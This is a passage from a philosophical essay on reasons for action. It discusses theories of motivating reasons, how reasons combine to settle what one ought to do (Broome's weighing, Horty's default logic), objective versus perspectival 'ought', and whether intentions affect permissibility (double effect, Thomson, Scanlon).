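Dancy objects that psychologism would make it impossible to act for a good reason. He thinks that any theory of motivating reasons must satisfy the "normative constraint", that the reason for which someone acts must be the sort of thing that could be among the reasons in favour of acting that way. The reason in favour of bringing in the tulips, for example, is that the temperature has dropped, which is something that is the case. A state of mind, like a table, is not something that is the case. So if our motivating reasons were always states of mind, they could never be among the reasons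 that favour what we do. The Chancellor could introduce a tax that would reduce child obesity, but the fact that it would do so could not be her reason for introducing it.

One response is that motivating reasons are *facts about* our states of mind. On this view, if Jo runs because she is late, her reason is that she believes she is late. Such a fact can favour an action, but usually not the one the person takes. In Alvarez's example, a man falsely believes, because of paranoid delusions, that the British security service MI5 is following him. The fact that he believes this is a good reason for him to see a psychiatrist. But when he goes about incognito, the reason he has in mind is that, as he thinks, MI5 is following him, not that he believes it is. People sometimes act on facts about their own minds, as this man would if he went to the psychiatrist, but mostly they act on facts, or supposed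 facts, about other things.

Many philosophers treat it as a truism that when someone acts for a normative reason, that reason is the same thing as their motivating reason. Susanne Mantel, in *No reason for identity*, sees no convincing arguments for this and suggests that a motivating reason could instead *represent* a normative one. If so, we could act for a good reason even though the reason that moves us is always distinct from the reason that favours what we do.

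In her book *Determined by Reasons*, Mantel also argues that normative and motivating reasons must be different because we count them differently. Suppose Paul is hungry, and two people bring him food. One thinks "Paul is hungry", and the other, who does not know his name, thinks "that man is hungry". Only one fact about Paul's hunger favours feeding him, but the two people seem to have different thoughts and so, on Mantel's view, different motivating reasons. Each thought corresponds to the fact without being identical to it.

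A critic could say it is a truism that a good reason can be identical to the reason someone acts for. If Paul's being hungry is a good reason to feed him, and someone feeds him for that reason, then that reason is the one they acted for. Mantel can answer that we use the words "that Paul is hungry" for both the fact and the thought, so using the same words for both reasons does not show that they are the same thing.

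Even if Mantel is right, her view gives little support to psychologism. She takes motivating reasons to be the contents of our mental states, and the content of a mental state is not itself a mental state. A defender of psychologism could adapt her idea by saying that the state of believing that Paul is hungry corresponds to the fact that he is. But this would mostly amount to denying Dancy's constraint as he meant it. He wanted to know how what moves us could itself favour the action, and on this view it never does.

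### Othello's mistake

If reasons are not states of mind, the natural alternative is that they are all facts. This view, *factualism*, works well when people are right about their situation. In an example from Edgar Phillips, a man staring into a tree is asked why, and he says that there is a golden oriole in it. If there is, he seems to have explained what he is doing by giving his reason for doing it. But Othello kills Desdemona because he falsely believes that she has betrayed him, so his reason cannot be the fact that she has.

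Psychologism can easily explain actions based on false beliefs. Othello believed that Desdemona had betrayed him, and he would have believed it in the same way if she had. Davidson says of a man who steps on your toes because he thinks you stepped on his that the belief "alone, true or false, explains" what he does. Psychologism therefore has the advantage of giving the same kind of explanation whether or not people are mistaken. Its drawback is that it makes Othello's reason a state he was in, when he thought he was responding to something Desdemona had done.

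Alvarez, who defends factualism, says that Othello had only an *apparent* reason for killing Desdemona. In her view, when what people act on is false, it merely seems to them to be a reason. She can still distinguish the killing from something done for no reason, such as drumming one's fingers on a table. She can say that Othello acted intentionally, that something moved him, and that the fact that he believed Desdemona unfaithful explains his action, while denying only that what moved him was a reason.

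The third option is *propositionalism*, which holds that a motivating reason is a proposition the agent believes, whether true or false. On this view, Othello's reason was the false proposition that Desdemona had betrayed him. He would have given that reason himself, and the view lets us say that he acted for a reason in the same sense as he would have if she had betrayed him.

Peter Unger objects that the view that a reason can be false leads us to contradict ourselves. Suppose a man hurries to a shop because he thinks it is about to close. It seems inconsistent to say that his reason was that the shop was about to close, but that it wasn't about to close. If a reason could be false, there should be nothing wrong with saying this.

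Propositionalists can reply that we should instead say, "His reason was that, as he thought, the shop was about to close." But a factualist can accept this sentence too, and say that "as he thought" marks the reason as only apparent. So I doubt that Unger's sentence can settle the dispute on its own. It does seem to show that when we say without qualification that someone's reason was that the shop was closing, we normally imply that the shop was closing.

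Propositionalists need not claim that this falsehood explains the killing, because a motivating reason need not also be an explanatory one.

It is also unclear how propositionalism fits with the normative constraint. Dancy, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia counts among its defenders, denies that *normative* reasons are propositions, because propositions only represent how things are. Anyone who agrees with him but thinks that Othello's reason was literally a proposition will need something like Mantel's view that motivating and normative reasons correspond.

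Psychologism still has defenders. Wolfgang Freitag, in *Reasons and 'because'*, argues that when people give their reasons by saying "because p", they are expressing a belief rather than describing a fact. On this view, if Othello says "because she betrayed me", he expresses his belief that she did, and that belief is his reason. The way people talk about their reasons would therefore not show that reasons are outside the mind. The argument seems most plausible when people give their own reasons. When I say that Othello's reason was that Desdemona had betrayed him, I am not expressing a belief of mine, and I am not obviously expressing his.

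Others, called *disjunctivists*, hold that someone who acts on a fact and someone who acts on a mistake have reasons of different kinds. Keshav Singh, in *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons*, argues that disjunctivism, psychologism and factualism all fail to capture the ordinary concept of a motivating reason.

### Do you have to know your reason?

Even when people are right, they may be right by luck. Suppose you glance at a clock that shows five and leave for an appointment. The clock has stopped, but it happens to be five. Your belief that it is five is justified and true, but the fact that it is five does not seem to have guided you. You would still have left if you had looked at the same clock at four.

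John Hyman, Jennifer Hornsby and others conclude that to act on a fact you must know it. Dustin Locke disagrees, using an example from the theory of knowledge. A man driving through an area full of fake barns, which are just façades, happens to look at the only real one. Most philosophers think he does not know that it is a barn, since he could so easily have been looking at a fake. But if he drives towards it, Locke thinks the fact that it is a barn could still be guiding him.

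J. J. Cunningham, in *Knowledgeably Responding to Reasons*, discusses two cases that clarify the disagreement. In the first, Edmund's mother tells him that the ice on the pond is too thin to skate on. She thinks it is thick and is trying to trick him, but it is in fact thin. Edmund stays off the ice, but apparently not because it is thin. In the second case, which is Locke's, aliens disguised as Edmund's mother have invaded the house, and any of them would have told him that the ice was safe. By chance he asks his real mother, who has inspected the ice and tells him the truth. Edmund doesn't know that the ice is thin in either case, if we accept the usual verdict about the barns. But Locke thinks that in the second case Edmund does stay off the ice because it is thin. He proposes that what matters is whether the fact explains the belief. The thin ice explains Edmund's belief in the second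 case, since his mother saw it, but not in the first.

Cunningham doubts that Edmund is responding to the fact even in the second case. He compares Edmund to Gordon, who picks up the one real gin and tonic from among about a dozen convincing fakes. The gin in the glass helps explain why Gordon believes it is gin. But he could not tell it from the others and could easily have picked up a fake instead, so it seems to be an accident that his action fits the facts.

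Cunningham also argues that a fact can be our reason without explaining our belief in it. Billy takes the bus to Main Street because all the coffee houses in town are there. He believes this because he has seen many coffee houses on Main Street and none anywhere else. The general fact that they are *all* there does not seem to explain his belief, but he knows it, and it is his reason for taking the bus. If we weakened Locke's condition to require only that the belief be explained by something that makes the fact probable, Edmund would meet it in the first case too. His mother is normally reliable, so her telling him that the ice is thin makes it probable that it is.

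I find the case of Billy more convincing than the case of Gordon. If it works, it is also a problem for Raz, who requires the fact to explain the belief. But it does not show that knowledge is necessary. Perhaps there is a connection between facts and beliefs, weaker than knowledge, that Billy has, Edmund has only in the second case, and the man with the stopped clock lacks. Nobody in this debate seems to have a fully satisfying account of that connection.

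### What the answer changes

Part of this dispute is about words. If one philosopher calls Desdemona's supposed betrayal Othello's motivating reason, and another calls it only an apparent reason, they may still agree about what happened and how badly he behaved. Both can say that nothing favoured the killing, that he thought something did, and that he was far too ready to believe Iago. To decide how much to blame him, we ask whether he should have believed Iago and whether even a real betrayal could have excused him, and neither question depends on what we call his reason.

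Whether a falsehood can be a reason depends on what is central to being a reason. It can be one if reasons are essentially things we can reason from, but not if they are essentially things that explain, or that help to determine what we ought to do. The answer matters to theories that explain other things in terms of reasons, but I don't think it changes the verdict on Othello.

Other parts of the debate make more difference to how we judge people. It matters whether you poisoned Charles to save him pain or to get him out of the way, and we need an account, Davidson's or another, of what makes one of these your reason. It also matters what people respond to. If someone pulls a stranger out of a river, we normally admire her for responding to the stranger's danger. We would think of her differently if her reason had been a fact about her own mind, such as that she would feel guilty if she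 walked away.

The knowledge condition could also affect how we judge actions. Suppose a nurse gives a patient a drug at five, as he should, but only because he looked at a stopped clock that happened to show the right time. If acting on a fact requires knowing it, he did not give the drug because it was time to. It is harder to say whether he deserves less credit, since he may have been as careful as a nurse whose clock was working.

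## How do reasons settle whether an action is right?

If a drug is due at five and a nurse gives it then because a stopped clock happens to show five, the nurse has still given it at the right time. So to judge whether someone did the right thing, it seems we should look at all the reasons for and against it, including any the person overlooked. But there are often several reasons on each side, and we need to know how they combine to settle whether the action is right.

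*The Explanation View* (Logins 2022) gives the example of a parent who has picked up his children from school and finds that they have taken another child's scarf by mistake. It is winter, and going back would make the family late for dinner. We can give these reasons invented weights. The risk that the other child gets cold counts 3 in favour of going back, the fact that the scarf belongs to someone else counts 2 in favour, and being late counts 4 against. The reasons in favour add up to 5, which is more than 4, so the parent ought to go back.

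John Broome calls this a *weighing explanation* and compares it to explaining why a two-pan balance tips. The dinner is the weightiest single reason, but the other two together outweigh it. If the day were mild, the first reason would disappear, leaving 2 against 4, and the parent ought to drive home. If the dinner counted 5, the two sides would be equal and he could do either.

Broome does not think the weights have to be this exact, or even that they have to be added together. But John Hawthorne and Ofra Magidor point out that if reasons do not combine as weights do, it is much less clear what a weighing explanation is.

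### When the weights do not add up

Suppose you are deciding whether to go for a run. Your health counts 4 in favour. Heat would count 3 against and rain 2 against, so you ought to run if it is hot and dry or cool and wet. If it is both hot and wet, addition gives 5 against, which implies that you ought to stay in. But rain can be very pleasant on a hot day, so hot, wet weather may be the best of the three for a run.

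A defender of addition could say that we misdescribed the reasons. The reason not to run in the heat was that you would overheat, and the reason not to run in the rain was that you would get cold. In warm rain you would do neither, so there is nothing to add up. This seems right about the example, but we then have to work out how heat and rain affect each other before we can give either a weight, so most of the judging happens before we add anything.

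Addition also goes wrong when we count one reason twice. That you like dancing is a reason to go to a party, and so is the fact that there will be dancing, but we should not add their weights as if they were two separate reasons. Fogal and Risberg give a similar example in *Explaining Normative Reasons*. If Candice sees smoke in a room, we could say that her reason to believe there is a fire is that she sees smoke, that there is smoke in the room, or that smoke is a sign of fire, but it would be odd to say that she has three reasons. They conclude that how we ordinarily talk about reasons is a poor guide to how many things separately count in favour of something.

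The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes further worries about weight. Some philosophers think that certain moral reasons "silence" others. If a prank would kill an innocent person, perhaps the fun of it is no reason to do it, rather than a weak reason that the death outweighs. Weighing also seems to imply that we must always do what the weightiest reasons favour, but we often think it is fine to do something that is merely good enough.

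Fogal and Risberg suggest that we think of reasons as exerting forces instead. Suppose your friend Andreas tells you something, and another friend, Mira, tells you it is false. Her testimony *opposes* his. If she tells you instead that Andreas is a liar, she *undermines* his testimony, so it gives you less reason to believe him. You might end up equally unsure either way, but for different reasons. Opposition is like a second force pushing back against the first, while undermining is like a weakening of the first force. Heat and rain seem to undermine each other, each weakening the other's force.

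### Broome's definition

Broome uses weighing explanations to say what a reason is. He starts with a simpler kind of reason, which he calls *pro toto*. A pro toto reason to do something is an explanation of why you ought to do it. For example, you ought to visit Mr Reed because he is the best dentist around.

This can't be the only kind of reason, because we often have reasons to do things that we ought not to do. In Fogal and Risberg's example, Nils has a reason to drink soda because it is tasty, but he ought not to, because it is unhealthy. The taste can't explain why he ought to drink it, since he ought not to. Broome therefore defines a *pro tanto* reason for an action as something that plays the "for" role in a weighing explanation of why you ought to do it, why you ought not to, or why neither is the case. The taste of soda plays the "for" role in explaining why Nils ought not to drink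 it.

Stephen Kearns and Daniel Star think this definition is circular, because we need to know what it is to count in favour of an action before we can say which facts play the "for" role. Broome answers that we can tell from the structure of the explanation, since in an explanation of why you ought to do something, the "for" side is the winning side. Kearns and Star ask how we can tell which side wins without already weighing what counts in favour of what. This seems to confuse what it is for a side to win with how we find out that it has won. But ties still look like a problem for Broome, because neither side wins, and it is unclear how we could tell from the structure alone which side contains the reasons for acting.

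John Brunero raises a different problem, which Logins illustrates with an example about a holiday. You broke your leg three weeks ago, so you ought not to travel to the seaside, even though the weather there is lovely and a friend has offered you a house for free. On Broome's account, the weather and the house play a role in explaining why you ought not to go. Broome also thinks that one thing explains another just when the second is so because the first is. So it seems that you ought not to go partly because the weather is lovely, which sounds absurd.

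Broome could reply that "because" applies only to the explanation as a whole. You ought not to go because the state of your leg outweighs the weather and the free house. This seems sensible, but it means that a fact can play a role in an explanation without itself explaining anything. The definition then has less to do with explanation than it first seemed to.

### Raz's objections

Raz's first objection to Broome is about weak-willed people who act for a genuine but lesser reason. Suppose the parent knows that he ought to return the scarf, but he is hungry and drives home so as not to miss dinner. Broome gives the dinner a role in explaining why the parent ought to go back, as a reason against going back that is outweighed. But Raz says that the dinner's ability to motivate the parent does not depend on that role. This seems right, because the dinner itself attracts the parent, and it would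 attract him whatever it was weighed against.

Broome could answer that a definition of reasons need not mention everything they do. We could define a kidney by what it does for the blood, even though people also eat kidneys. But if Raz's nexus holds, it is no accident that reasons can motivate us, and Broome needs to explain why the facts that figure in weighing explanations are also facts that people can act on.

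Raz's other objection was that having no reasons either way differs from having undefeated reasons on both sides, although the verdict is the same. Broome's definition separates the two cases. There is usually nothing to weigh when you decide which sock to put on first, but when you choose between two careers, there may be much to be said for each, and you need a weighing explanation to show why neither is the one you ought to choose. Raz can agree and still say that the reasons are what matter here, and that we can learn very little about them from the verdict.

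The career case also shows a limit of the balance. An extra gram will tip two evenly loaded pans, but you may be just as torn between the careers after one employer offers you slightly more money. It seems that your reasons were not equal in the way two weights can be, even though neither side defeated the other.

### Evidence, goodness, answers and support

According to Wedgwood's *The Pitfalls of ‘Reasons’*, Kearns and Star hold that a fact is a reason for you to do something if and only if it is evidence that you ought to do it. The fact that the other child may get cold is evidence that the parent ought to go back, and the fact that dinner is nearly ready is evidence that he ought not to. Evidence can conflict and vary in strength, so this view easily accounts for reasons that are outweighed.

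Broome objects that when a very reliable newspaper says a minister ought to resign, its saying so is evidence that she ought to, but not a reason for her to resign. The reason is presumably something she did. Kearns and Star can deny that the article strengthens the case against her once we know what she did, because it might then give us no further evidence. But they must still count the article as a reason for her to resign if it is evidence that she should, which is hard to believe. If she resigned only because of the article, we would want to know what she thought she had done wrong.

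Finlay thinks a pro tanto reason explains why an action would be good, to some degree, for some end. He counts any possible outcome that is salient in the context as an end, even if nobody is pursuing it. Going back would be good for keeping the other child warm, and driving home for having dinner on time. This account lets him give "reason" one meaning throughout. In *Explaining Reasons*, he takes its ordinary use in explanations as basic and treats normative reasons as a special case.

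Fogal and Risberg object that this gives us either too few reasons or too many. If only important kinds of goodness count, such as moral goodness, then the fact that an action would be morally good cannot be a reason to do it, because that fact does not explain itself. If every kind counts, we get reasons that do not seem to favour anything. For example, the fact that a poison is tasteless explains why putting it in someone's tea would be good for the purpose of murdering them.

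Finlay could accept that this is a reason relative to that end, and point out that detectives talk this way. But when we want to know whether someone ought to use the poison, we don't care how well it would serve a murderer's purposes. So we still need to know which ends matter, and Finlay's definition does not seem to specify them.

Logins thinks reasons are appropriate answers to "why should I?" questions, some of which ask for explanations and some for arguments. Finlay replies that "why" always asks for an explanation, though what needs explaining may not be obvious. Suppose someone asks why dolphins are not fish and you say that marine biologists all agree they aren't. This is a good argument, but it does not seem to be a reason *why* they are not fish. Logins agrees that it isn't. Finlay thinks it would be a suitable answer only if the question meant "why do you *think* dolphins are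 not fish?" Similarly, we could say that the newspaper explains why someone might think the minister should resign, but not why she should.

Fogal and Risberg develop Fogal's view that reasons explain why there is support for an action, and add that stronger reasons provide more of it. Because support comes in amounts, their definition can allow for outweighed reasons without mentioning weighing. They also require that a reason provide support directly. This requirement matters in the scarf case because whether the other child gets cold depends on how the molecules in the air move, and we would not want to count facts about molecules as further reasons to return the scarf.

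Others think no informative definition is possible. T. M. Scanlon says that a reason is something that counts in favour of something, and that if we ask how, the only answer seems to be "by providing a reason for it". Fogal and Risberg point out that, taken literally, this makes a reason something that provides a reason, which must provide another, and so on. They suggest that Scanlon should have said that a reason provides *reason*, without the article, which they take to mean the same as support.

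Someone who is puzzled about how a fact could favour an action will probably be just as puzzled about how it could be a source of support. Fogal and Risberg admit that their definition may seem almost trivial, and they leave open whether we can say more about what support is. Their view does have an advantage over Scanlon's in accounting for strength, because it starts with amounts of support. If we start with the idea of a reason, we have to account for strength separately, since one fact can be a stronger reason than another but cannot be *more of a reason*.

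All of these views allow that the parent ought to take back the scarf. They differ more on what to call a reason, as in the newspaper and poison examples, than on how to reach a verdict from the reasons.

### Rules instead of weights

Raz regards talk of the weight of reasons as a metaphor. He says we actually reason from propositions about various reasons to a conclusion about what to do. He also notes that many general claims about what we ought to do have exceptions. For example, people ought to pay their debts punctually and they ought to vote, but on a particular day someone might be able to do only one of these. On Raz's account, such a claim is true if some reason applies in every case the claim covers and is conclusive in at least some of them. We can understand the claim without being able to list its exceptions.

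The philosopher John Horty has developed a logic for reasoning with rules of this kind. In *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, he says that reasons come from *default rules*, which allow us to draw a conclusion unless something interferes. If we know only that Tweety is a bird, we can conclude that Tweety flies. If we then learn that Tweety is a penguin, we should conclude that it does not, because the rule that penguins do not fly is stronger than the rule that birds do.

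Horty starts with some facts, some default rules and a *priority order*, which says which rules are stronger than others. The order need not rank every pair. He then asks which of the rules we should accept, and calls any selection of them a *scenario*. Given a scenario, he defines four terms:

- A rule is *triggered* if its premise follows from the facts together with the conclusions of the rules we have accepted.
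- A rule is *conflicted* if the denial of its conclusion follows from those same facts and conclusions.
- A rule is *defeated* if there is a stronger triggered rule whose conclusion contradicts its own.
- A rule is *binding* if it is triggered and is neither conflicted nor defeated.

A reason is the premise of a triggered rule. A scenario is *stable* if the rules we have accepted are exactly the binding ones. With a few complications, the stable scenarios are the ones we should adopt. (One complication is that "if A, conclude A" can be stable although nothing else supports it, so Horty needs a way to exclude rules that support only themselves.)

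We can apply this to the joke that is funny but will embarrass someone in the room. One rule says to tell a joke if it is funny, and the other says not to tell it if it will embarrass someone. Suppose the embarrassment rule is stronger. There are four scenarios:

| Rules accepted | Triggered | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Both | Neither | Funny | Embarrassing | No |
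| Funny | Both | Embarrassing | Funny | Neither | No |
| Embarrassing | Both | Funny | Funny | Embarrassing | Yes |
| Both | Both | Both | Funny | Neither | No |

Only the third scenario is stable, so you ought not to tell the joke. The fact that it is funny is still a reason to tell it, because a rule can be triggered and defeated at the same time.

If neither rule is stronger, there are two stable scenarios, one in which you tell the joke and one in which you don't. Horty's own example is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. The rules are that Quakers are pacifists and that Republicans are not. One option Horty considers is simply to choose a scenario, which seems odd if we want to know whether Nixon was a pacifist but sensible if we are deciding what to do. Choosing also fits what Raz says about undefeated reasons. If no rules bear on the choice, the only stable scenario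 is the empty one, whereas if there are undefeated reasons on both sides, there are two. A minor extra reason to take one of the jobs need not settle which to take, because we need not rank it above the reasons for taking the other.

But under Horty's definitions, weaker reasons do not add up to outweigh a stronger one. In the scarf case, the dinner was a stronger reason than either of the reasons for going back. If we turn the three reasons into rules and rank them 4, 3 and 2, the dinner rule defeats each of the others, and the parent should drive home. To get the original verdict, we have to add a rule that says to go back if the scarf both belongs to someone else and they may get cold, and rank this rule above the dinner rule. This is less convenient than adding 3 and 2, but it does not commit us to the view that combining reasons always makes them stronger, which was the mistake about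 heat and rain.

The logic deals with heat and rain by letting one rule *exclude* another, so that the excluded rule cannot be triggered. Horty takes an example from Raz in which Colin is deciding whether to send his son to a private school. The school would give his son a good education, but sending him there would undermine support for public education. Colin has promised to consider only his son's interests, so a further rule excludes the one about public education. The effect on public education is therefore no reason at all in this setting, however important it would otherwise be. Similarly, a further rule could exclude the usual rules about heat and rain when it is hot and raining.

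Jonathan Dancy argues that morality does not depend on general principles, because a fact can be a reason in one situation and no reason in another. Horty discusses this argument in *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), and his logic seems to block the inference. The rule about rain is general, and we can keep it even though rain stops being a reason not to run in hot weather.

Several philosophers think that excluding a reason just means reducing its weight to zero. Horty disagrees. In his example, a captain orders a soldier to do something, a major orders him not to, and a colonel tells him to ignore the major. The soldier should obey the captain. Horty thinks that if we exclude the major's order by lowering its weight, we must also exclude every weaker reason, including the captain's order. This follows if we exclude every reason below some threshold, as he proposed in an earlier theory. But we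 could instead reduce the weight of the major's order to zero and leave the captain's unchanged, so the example does not seem to refute the general idea.

Horty says that priorities can come from how specific a rule is, how reliable its source is, or who has authority, and that we can use further default rules to work them out. It is easy to see why the rule about penguins takes priority over the rule about birds, but harder to say why embarrassing someone should matter more than amusing everybody else. The same question arises for Broome's numbers. Once somebody has supplied the rules and their order, the conclusion follows mechanically, but most moral disagreements are about the order.

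### The light switch

So far we have assumed that we know which facts to count. Judith Thomson imagines that you come home and flip the light switch. By a coincidence that nobody could have foreseen, this causes a small flash of lightning in your neighbour's house and burns them badly. If we count the burn, whether as a weight on the scales or as one of Horty's facts, it easily outweighs the convenience of having the light on. If we leave it out, nothing is wrong with flipping the switch.

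*Objectivists*, including Thomson, think that all the facts count, so you ought not to flip it. *Perspectivists* think that a fact bears on what you ought to do only if it is within your perspective, which may mean that you know it, could know it, or reasonably believe it. Some perspectivists conclude that the burn is not a reason for you to leave the switch alone. Others accept that it is a reason but deny that it affects what you ought to do.

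Raz's nexus does not obviously settle this, since, as with the earthquake, you could respond to the danger if you knew about it.

One argument for perspectivism is that it seems harsh to say you acted wrongly when you had no way of knowing. Objectivists can reply that you acted wrongly but were not to blame. They can also point to advice. If I knew about the lightning, I would tell you that you ought not to touch the switch, and I would seem to be telling you something that was already true. A perspectivist might say that my warning *makes* it true by bringing the danger within your perspective. But that doesn't seem to be what I meant, since I warned you because of what would happen to your neighbour.

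A variation on Thomson's case seems to favour the perspectivist. Suppose there are three switches. You know that one of the first two will light the room perfectly and the other will burn your neighbour, but you don't know which is which. The third will give you a dim light and harm nobody. Relative to all the facts, you ought to flip the switch that lights the room perfectly. But it would be reckless to try either of the first two, so the sensible choice is the third, even though you know it isn't the one that all the facts favour. So when we deliberate, we can't always be trying to do what we ought to do relative to all the facts.

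Many philosophers conclude that "ought" has more than one sense. Wedgwood imagines watching from a tower as a man makes his way through a maze. You could say that the man ought to turn left, because that is the way out, or that he ought to turn right, because all his evidence points that way. Both seem true, but he can't be obligated, in the same sense, both to turn left and not to. Wedgwood also considers a harmless man who, as far as you can reasonably tell, is about to kill you and your children. He says that you ought to shoot the man in one sense and ought not to in another, and he thinks it is a pseudo-problem whether you *really* have a reason to shoot.

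In the light switch case, it seems best to say that you ought to leave the switch alone relative to all the facts, but that you may flip it relative to what you know.

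## Does an action's permissibility depend on the reasons it was done for?

Whether you are permitted to flip a light switch may depend on what you know. Some philosophers think that whether an action is permissible can also depend on why you do it. They usually defend this view with a pair of examples about war.

Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, describes pilots whose country is fighting off an unjust invasion. One pilot, the strategic bomber, has orders to destroy a munitions factory, and he foresees that his bombs will also kill the children in a nearby hospital. Another, the terror bomber, has orders to bomb a children's hospital to terrify the enemy population into suing for peace. Even if both raids would kill the same number of children and contribute equally to ending the war, many people think that only the strategic bomber may go ahead.

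The traditional explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas. Augustine had held that it is wrong to kill even in self-defence. Aquinas thought that defending yourself could have two effects, your survival and your attacker's death, and that you might intend only the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a later version by Joseph Mangan, on which you may do something that you foresee will have a bad effect if it meets four conditions:

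1. The act is good in itself, or at least neutral.
2. You intend the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. You have a serious enough reason to allow the bad effect.

The strategic bomber can meet all four conditions if the factory is important enough. The terror bomber fails the second and third because the children's deaths are his means of ending the war. He fails them even though he wants peace and would be sorry about the children.

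The doctrine does not excuse every harm that people foresee without intending. A doctor who gave a lethal dose of morphine for kidney stones might intend only to relieve the pain, but his act would still fail the fourth condition. Michael Walzer adds that people who cause harm as a side effect must be willing to take some extra risk themselves to reduce it.

It can be hard to tell what is a means and what is a side effect. Catholic writers have traditionally held that a doctor may remove a pregnant woman's cancerous uterus, foreseeing that the foetus will die, but may not perform an abortion to save her life. Yet it is hard to see why the death would be a side effect in the first case and a means in the second. Joshua Knobe's research suggests another problem, since it finds that we are more likely to say someone did something intentionally if we disapprove of it. If someone diverts a runaway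 trolley onto a workman to save a rare wildflower, we may say he intended the death, but call it a side effect if he was saving five people, although it plays the same part in both plans. So the intentions we cite to explain a verdict may already depend on that verdict.

### Looking inward

Thomson's main objection concerns the advice the doctrine would have us give. Suppose a pilot has orders to bomb a town that contains a munitions factory and a children's hospital, and he asks us whether he may. If the doctrine is right, it seems we should answer that he may if he would be aiming at the factory, but not if he would be aiming at the children. Thomson finds it absurd that the pilot should settle the matter by "looking inward for the intention" he would have. Presumably he should think about the factory, the hospital and the war instead.

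Thomson also describes Alfred, who wants his dying wife to die sooner. He buys what he thinks is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson says that he may give it to her, since his wife needs it to live. She concludes that the intention someone would act with never affects whether they may do the act. Alfred would be gravely at fault, but in her view people can be at fault for doing something permissible, just as they can be blameless for doing something wrong.

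Alfred's case may not show this much. Giving his wife the stuff is permissible relative to all the facts, but not relative to what he believes, and the same would be true of a loving husband who thought it was poison. So the case may seem odd because of Alfred's mistake. Liao (2012) argues more generally, in *Intentions and Moral Permissibility*, that confounding factors undermine the cases that Thomson and others use.

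Another of Thomson's cases avoids this problem. A dying patient in great pain wants a drug that will kill him but is the only thing that will relieve the pain. His doctor knows all this and gives him the drug, but she dislikes him and relishes the thought of his death. It would be strange to say that he must wait for a doctor with better intentions. (The case is largely hypothetical, since opioids rarely hasten death when doctors use them properly.) A defender of double effect could reply that an early death may not harm this patient, in which case the doctrine does not apply. The pilot's request for advice is harder to dismiss, because the children's deaths are plainly bad.

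Some defenders have tried to restate the doctrine so that the pilot need not examine his own intentions. FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, says that objections like Thomson's rest on a misunderstanding of the role of intention in the doctrine, and he reformulates it using the distinction between types of act and particular acts. Frugé (2019), in *Possible intentions and the doctrine of double effect*, appeals to possible intentions. If permissibility depends on whether someone *could* drop these bombs with an acceptable aim, the pilot can find out by looking at a map. But then a pilot who bombs the factory only because he hates the children next door seems to do something permissible. Such a doctrine could still prohibit a raid on a hospital with no factory nearby, but it would no longer make permissibility depend on a pilot's actual reasons.

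Thomson is not sure that the two raids differ in principle. Suppose a pilot bombs a town with both a munitions factory and a children's hospital, and Bad surrenders because of the children's deaths, not the loss of munitions. She does not think this could show that the pilot was wrong to drop the bombs. Perhaps terror bombing is wrong only because it is mostly or always unnecessary, but unnecessary strategic bombing is wrong too.

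### Deciding and criticising

T. M. Scanlon agrees that the pilot should not examine his own intentions to decide whether the bombing is permissible, but he thinks terror bombing is wrong and wants to explain why without appealing to intentions. He first gave his explanation in his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility* and developed it in *Moral Dimensions* (2008).

He starts from the idea that we can use a moral principle either to decide what to do or to criticise how someone else decided. Suppose I break a promise for profit. You might say that I was wrong to treat my own profit as a good enough reason. This is a fair criticism of how I decided, but breaking the promise was wrong because I had promised. If I had asked you beforehand why I shouldn't break it, you would not have said "because you would be aiming at your own profit".

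Lillehammer (2010) explains in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* that Scanlon separates two questions about an action. The deliberative question is whether someone may do it, which for Scanlon depends on whether a principle that nobody could reasonably reject allows it. The critical question is whether they took the right considerations into account in the right way. The answer to the critical question affects the action's *meaning*, Scanlon's term for the significance, for them and for others, of their willingness to do it for the reasons they had.

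An action can be permissible and still have a bad meaning. Gibbard, in *Shoulds and Shouldn’ts*, imagines a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture solely for the good publicity. He does what morality requires, but his victim has no reason to think better of him. (For Scanlon, blame responds to an action's meaning.)

On this account, terror bombing is wrong because there is no adequate justification for it. Some killing that would normally be wrong is permissible in war, but only for a military objective, with enough care to limit civilian casualties, and only if the expected casualties are proportionate to the objective. Destroying a munitions factory is a military objective, but killing civilians is not, even if killing them would shorten the war. A terror bomber reasons badly because he thinks that demoralising the public justifies the raid. Scanlon thinks we are tempted to mistakenly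 infer from this that the bomber's reasoning is what makes the raid wrong.

Scanlon treats medical cases similarly. Suppose a hospital has enough of a drug to save either five patients or one patient whose illness is more advanced. It may give the drug to the five. Now suppose the five need organ transplants instead, and the hospital can get the organs by withholding the drug from the one. This seems clearly wrong, although in both cases the hospital lets one patient die and saves five. According to double effect, the hospital intends the death only in the second case. Scanlon says that other people's need for a drug can limit your claim to it, but their need for your organs cannot, because you have a special claim to your own body.

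This seems a plausible account of the transplant case, but it resembles double effect. Scanlon considers a general rule that benefits to others from someone's death cannot justify killing them, except in self-defence. This is close to Mangan's third condition without the second. The rule also faces an old counterexample. Suppose you can turn a runaway trolley away from five people onto a side track where it will hit one person, but the side track loops back to the five, so that only hitting the one will stop the trolley. Many people think you may turn it, although the five then benefit from the one being hit. Scanlon admits that any defensible rule may have to be weaker and more complicated.

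Defenders of double effect are also probably not just confusing the two questions. A strategic bomber might care nothing for the children he will kill, while a terror bomber agonises over killing children and sincerely believes that he will save many more lives. The terror bomber seems to reason less badly, or at least to be a better man. Yet defenders of the doctrine would permit the strategic bomber to go ahead and forbid the terror bomber, which suggests that they are not just inferring permissibility from how well the pilots deliberate.

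### When intentions matter indirectly

Scanlon thinks that intentions can sometimes make a difference, for example by helping us predict what someone will do. If I break a promise to hurt you, you have more to worry about than if I break it because I am tired, since I may look for other ways to hurt you. Similarly, a pilot who wants to kill children may come back for a second run after he has destroyed the factory. In these cases the likely harm counts against the action, and the intention is only evidence of that harm.

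In other cases, people rely on assumptions about each other's intentions. Suppose you tell a close friend your strategy for an election, and she secretly plans to run for the same office. It would be wrong for her to let you go on. It would also normally be wrong for a friend to listen to your troubles if he finds them ludicrous and plans to use them in a comic novel. According to Scanlon, the wrong lies in letting you say things that you would not say if you understood the situation. Having these plans would not in itself be wrong.

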